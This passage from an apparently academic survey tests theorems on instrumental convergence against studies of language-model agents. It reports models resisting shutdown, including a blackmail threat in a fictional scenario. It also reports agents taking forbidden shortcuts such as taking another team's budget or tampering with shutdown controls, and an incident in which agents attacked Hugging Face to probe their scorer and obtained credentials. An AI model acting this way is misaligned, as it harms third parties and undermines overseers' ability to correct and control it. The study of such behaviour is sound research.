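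Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues against the idea that more resources always help. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if it promotes a goal, which seems to mean that it makes success more likely. Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some specific alternative. That alternative can't always be doing nothing. If a job candidate will be hired only by keeping quiet, then keeping quiet promotes the goal of getting the job, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would, because keeping quiet is doing nothing.

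The comparison matters because almost anyone has a reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison, but this is alarming only if they have to choose between the two. Similarly, extreme resources are better than none for almost any goal, but agents could usually acquire a moderate amount instead. Sharadin suggests that even a basic income for machines would keep them from having to choose between extreme resources and none. It would be more worrying if extreme resources were better than moderate ones for almost every goal, but someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with a dollar as with a million.

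Tarsney's framework already compares pairs of options, and it shows that the disagreement depends on whether moderate resources make success certain. If they do, extra resources add nothing. But moderate resources usually leave some chance of failure, except in simple cases like buying gum, and extra resources could reduce that chance a little. A maximiser with no other concerns would want the extra resources however small the benefit, unless acquiring them took effort, caused delay or carried risk. So the gum example shows how little extra resources may be worth, but not that moderate resources satisfy a maximiser.

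### Agents that don't quite maximise

Tarsney's results all assume that the agent maximises expected utility, but coherence arguments don't establish that advanced agents must do so. Some of the results still hold for a merely competent agent, such as the one described earlier that picks the best available outcome with probability q, otherwise chooses at random, and knows this about itself.

The result about inclusion is fragile. An agent that likes chocolate best is certain to get it if chocolate is the only option. If it can also have a hug, it may pick the hug by mistake, so it slightly prefers the smaller set. An agent that likes hugs best still prefers the larger set. The larger set is therefore preferred 50% of the time instead of 75%, even if q is 99.9%. The original advantage came from agents that were indifferent between the two sets, and a tiny risk of error makes them prefer the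 smaller one. The figure would return to 75% if the agent wrongly believed that it never made mistakes, or if it ignored very small differences.

Results with a margin are sturdier. If an agent's mistakes in the more powerful position cost it at most ε, it still does better there whenever the ideal gain is larger than ε. Complete control over the three outcomes has a large margin. Compared with leaving them to chance, it is worth an extra

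q(2 − b)/3

This is positive for every q above zero, so even a poor chooser gains from control if it gives up nothing to get it. When a bid for control is risky, whether the agent should make it depends on q. With b = 0.5, a perfect chooser should bid if its chance of success is above 50%. An agent with q = 0.5 would make worse use of control, so it should bid only if its chance is above 67%.

| Tarsney's result | For an agent that makes some mistakes |
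|---|---|
| Inclusion is strictly convergent | Can fail at any error rate if the agent allows for its errors |
| Interiority is absolutely convergent | Holds if the gain is larger than the cost of the errors |
| Permuted inclusion is weakly convergent | Holds for procedures that choose among whole lotteries by expected utility alone, but can fail for agents that err at each step |
| No ranking covers every pair of options | Holds: in the example of the two machines, errors costing less than 0.1 change neither choice |
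| Nearly absolute power attracts almost every agent | Holds if control is free and the agent chooses better than chance, but a risky bid needs better odds |

The table assumes that the agent evaluates its options correctly apart from its expected mistakes. An agent that never considers a bid for control, because nothing in its training resembled one, won't make one however good its odds are. An agent that overestimates its chances may try when an ideal agent would wait. To predict what a merely competent agent will do, we therefore need to know what it wants, which plans it considers, and how well it judges them.

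## Evidence from language-model agents

Language models are the most capable agents that researchers can test for goal-directedness and power-seeking. A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a command line, and showing it the results of its actions. Its goal usually comes from a written request, so researchers know what it should pursue. They can test how much of its ability it uses to pursue that goal, and whether more capable or more goal-directed models do more to gain power or avoid shutdown.

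### Ability and effort

A model that does a task badly may lack the ability, or it may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by testing each model's skills on their own and then checking how fully it used them in a larger task. Their measure is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

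Suppose stacking two blocks at random gives a tower 15 cm high on average, and a model measures blocks well enough to build a 17 cm tower. If its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows. Even Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, grant that this method could in theory allow for differences in ability.

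The models worked in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but the measurements had random errors of about 10%. They had four main tasks:

- Build the highest possible tower from two blocks.
- Work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, given the height of each block.
- Build those two towers, although some moves go wrong at random and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes appears.
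- Build the two towers without knowing the heights in advance.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially on tasks that required measuring blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfall may have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

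The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so the scores seem to reflect a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, but they still fell well short of what its skills allowed.

A model with a low score may still have other goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have taught the models to finish quickly or keep their answers short. Their measure covers only the goal in the prompt, so it can't distinguish a model that generally makes little effort from one that holds back effort for another goal. The scores are also out of date, since the models tested are from early 2025 or before. By June 2026, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks.

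### A model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI. The researchers gave the model a text map of a grid and asked it to move one square at a time towards a goal. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the goal's position and not just following a habit such as going right.

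When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, so it can pursue an intermediate goal when it needs one. But it also went for keys it didn't need. Without the door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

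The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained also collected useless keys, although their training rewards had made keys valuable. In both experiments, someone who saw only the collecting might have mistaken it for instrumental reasoning. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to check whether an agent still gathers a resource when it is useless.

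The researchers also trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and, on average, placed the goal within two squares of its true position. Of the model's mistaken moves, 57.9% would have been correct on the reconstructed map. The researchers take this as a sign that the model often pursues the goal using an inaccurate internal map.

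That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because about half of all possible moves on an open grid bring the agent closer to the goal, so many mistakes would look correct on a slightly wrong map by chance. Overall, the real map accounted for about 87% of the model's moves and the reconstructed one for 82.5%. The reconstructed maps did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes a match easier.

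The researchers ran a better test by altering the model's internal activity to shift where it represented the agent or the goal. The model's moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They had found information about the goal, but nothing like the separate "goal slot" that Carlsmith imagines.

The probes also showed signs of planning. One used the model's activity before it began to reason to predict its first five moves, and got all five right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, because an agent often takes several steps in the same direction. The model seems to plan at least roughly a few moves ahead, but gaining power usually takes much longer plans.

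### Systematic and random mistakes

If a model fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal, its failures should be consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' failures are by giving them the same tasks at least 30 times. They split the error into bias, which is the consistent part, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

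error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

On programming tasks, the model's code got 1 for each automatic test it passed and 0 for each it failed. If the code passes a test with probability p, then bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence for that test is p. It is 0 for a model that always fails and 0.5 for one that passes half the time.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more random their errors became. This was true even when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, although the two were about equally accurate.

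Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Combining several attempts or allowing the models more reasoning made errors less random.

Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If they are right, models may be poor at long plans for gaining power, which a single mistake can ruin. But their measure of incoherence also rises with competence. On a single programming test, a model that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9, and one that passes 10% of the time scores 0.1. This probably doesn't explain why scores rise on longer tasks, since models usually do worse on those. Still, a model with a high score may be pursuing the intended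 goal very reliably.

Random answers can also lead to consistent outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about disconnection differently almost every time. For open-ended questions like this, the researchers measured how much the content of the answers varied. A model that proposed a new way of staying on each time would give highly varied answers but always resist shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers a similar case, in which an agent picks its outcome at random and still usually avoids shutdown.

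### Shutdown and unclear instructions

In the most direct experiments on self-preservation, researchers threaten a model with shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes one in which Claude 4 read fictional emails suggesting that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a model can find and use a means of self-preservation, but in such a contrived story Claude may also have been playing the part it thought the story required.

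Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues used a simpler set-up, which Thorstad examines in more detail. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

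This looks like evidence that capable models resist shutdown more, but a less capable model may simply not find a way to continue. The instructions were also ambiguous, since the researchers had asked the models to finish the problems. Telling them to comply with shutdown requests made a large difference:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
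| Comply even if it interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. That information should have increased resistance in a model that was trying to preserve itself, so a conflict between two instructions explains these results better than self-preservation does.

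Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the resistance to clear instructions came from one model. These are good reasons not to infer that models will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. But the models' behaviour under the original instructions resembles that of Omohundro's chess robot. The models had a task, shutdown would have interrupted it, and they avoided shutdown without anyone telling them to.

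### Shortcuts in office work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to remove the ambiguity and the cues to role-play. They gave agents seven realistic computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one job, the agent must keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and could take credits from another team. In another, it must finish some analyses before its machine shuts down, and could tamper with the shutdown controls. The prompt never mentions the shortcut, so the agent has to discover it from files, logs and company policies.

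Ten models did each job three times in each of eight versions, for 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%.

| Version of the job | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden | 4 (1.9%) |
| Forbidden, with monitoring | 6 (2.9%) |
| Rule against it is vague | 14 (6.7%) |
| Forbidden, but success is critical | 4 (1.9%) |
| Forbidden, critical, and described in existential terms | 3 (1.4%) |
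| Permitted and useful | 17 (8.1%) |
| Permitted but useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| Forbidden, but the official procedure can't succeed | 37 (17.6%) |

The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is the most informative. The agents had permission in both versions, so the difference suggests that they took the shortcut mostly for what it would achieve. GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, also went for useless keys. Raising the stakes had almost no effect, but blocking the official procedure, which the agents had usually tried first, had a large effect.

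When the rule was clear and the official procedure could succeed, they took the shortcut in only 17 of 840 runs, or 2%.

Capability doesn't explain which models took shortcuts. Gemini 3 Flash took them in 17.3% of its runs and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. In one version of the budget job, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

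Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that the models were planning strategically against their users. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, the researchers blocked the official procedure again, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models of the policy reduced this to 4, and so did giving them an approved way to report the problem. Only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts clearly showed a model suspecting it was being tested, although a model could have suspected this without mentioning it.

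Several of the shortcuts, such as leaving hidden notes for a later session, have little to do with power. Even taking another team's credits served one particular job. The experiment is stronger evidence that models take useful means to an end than that different ends lead them to the same means.

### Does more training lead to more power-seeking?

A common worry is that reinforcement learning will make language models more like the agents in the theorems. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on versions of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive stages of its training. In the last stage, the model earned rewards for answers that a program could check, for example in maths and coding. The researchers gave each version the same 76 scenarios, which covered behaviours such as evading shutdown, self-copying and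 hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether the responses contained power-seeking or deceptive reasoning.

| Stage of training | Responses with such reasoning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
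| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The rate rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell well below where it started. The final model no longer showed the reasoning in 13 scenarios where the earliest copy had, but showed it in 3 where the earliest copy had not. In a preliminary test of a larger model in the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

These figures depend a good deal on the judge. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of responses at the peak and on 88% for the final model. The average score, which counts degrees of power-seeking, fell by only about a quarter. The researchers also cut off responses at a fixed length. If later copies reasoned for longer before planning, the cutoff may have removed more of their plans.

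The study also measures what a model writes in response to a scenario, and a model can describe a plan it would never carry out. The results still count against the simple expectation that more reinforcement learning always produces more power-seeking. They don't contradict the theorems, which don't imply this for any particular reward. A maths problem ends when the model gives its answer, so a model being trained on maths problems gains nothing by staying on longer or gathering resources.

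### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity exercise at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company had not intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes about 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a summary with the same title as METR's report.

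Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Many agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They soon worked out how to produce the proof without doing the task, but they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject the proof. Most agents that joined the attack were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several motives:

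| What the agents sought | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Whatever they might find | 44 |
| A way to reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of them was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or earlier attempts. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. The investigators couldn't run new tests on the prototype, and the scope they had agreed with OpenAI didn't cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

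The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up the check they feared, so they could have passed with the proof they already had. They attacked another company because they thought it might help, which illustrates that an agent's beliefs affect what it does as much as its goals do.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it thought the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher. But these concerns rarely stopped the agents. Few considered alerting a human, and none did.

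Many agents were also willing to give up their own chance of success. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs but might give other agents useful information. One reasoned that its prospects were "already near zero", so sacrificing itself was rational.

### Power, or a passing grade?

Access to another company's servers is power in the theorems' sense, because it would help with many goals. The agents' narrow aim of passing an exercise doesn't rule this out, since Omohundro's chess robot has a narrow aim too.

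The agents' reasons for wanting access matter, though. Details of the scorer are useful for little besides passing this exercise, but credentials and shared infrastructure are useful for many purposes, and two thirds of the agents in METR's sample showed an interest in them. One agent thought that general capabilities might help its peers, and a leading coordinator joined in the hope that old records would contain something new. Another coordinator seemed to lose interest after its helpers found no link between Hugging Face and the exercise, although its record ends soon afterwards. On the last day that METR examined, agents gained administrator credentials for an OpenAI system, and METR doesn't know whether or how they used them.

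The agents seem to have pursued one narrow goal and sought general-purpose access along the way. This is a real case of the behaviour Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but we can't infer from it whether most goals would lead agents to do the same, because these agents all had nearly the same goal. We also can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals, as Tarsney showed.

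The self-sacrifice fits the usual prediction least well. It shows that a capable agent won't always protect itself, even when it is willing to break rules. This is consistent with the theorems, since an agent that wants the group to succeed may have good reason to end its own run.

The incident is equally alarming whether or not it counts as power-seeking. One of the investigators calls it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. METR rates incidents by "overreach", meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, which includes using resources it wasn't meant to have. Evaluators can assess overreach without deciding which actions most goals would favour.

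### Which findings test the theorems

A direct test would keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. Researchers could put a model in the candy diagram, with candy as shutdown, and assign points to the three outcomes in every possible order. A model that only maximised its points would wait in four of the six cases, as the theorem predicts. That result would be reassuring, because the model would shut down whenever its users gave shutdown the most points. The test wouldn't cover the worrying case, a goal that nobody assigned, because researchers can't vary a goal they haven't identified.

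None of these studies made such a test, but some of them bear on what the theorems assume.

| Finding | Bearing on the theorems |
|---|---|
| Agents take useful shortcuts much more often than useless ones | Supports the assumption that choices depend on outcomes |
| Models use only part of their ability, and useless keys distract them | Counts against treating them as optimal for the stated goal |
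| Errors become more random over longer tasks | Bears on whether models can carry out long plans |
| Clear instructions largely remove resistance to shutdown | Supports retargetability |
| Models avoid shutdown to finish their maths problems | Resembles a prediction |
| Power-seeking reasoning rises and then falls during training | Tests a popular extrapolation, not a theorem |
| Agents break into Hugging Face to learn about their scorer | Resembles a prediction, for one kind of goal |

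The finding about instructions comes closest to meeting a condition of the theorems. In Turner and Tadepalli's terms, the prompt is a setting, and changing it can move a model's choice from staying on to shutting down. In the maths experiment, even Grok 4 complied with shutdown 98% of the time once the instruction was strong enough. Applying Turner and Tadepalli's theorem would also require a count of the prompts people might use, and nobody has made one for a language model.
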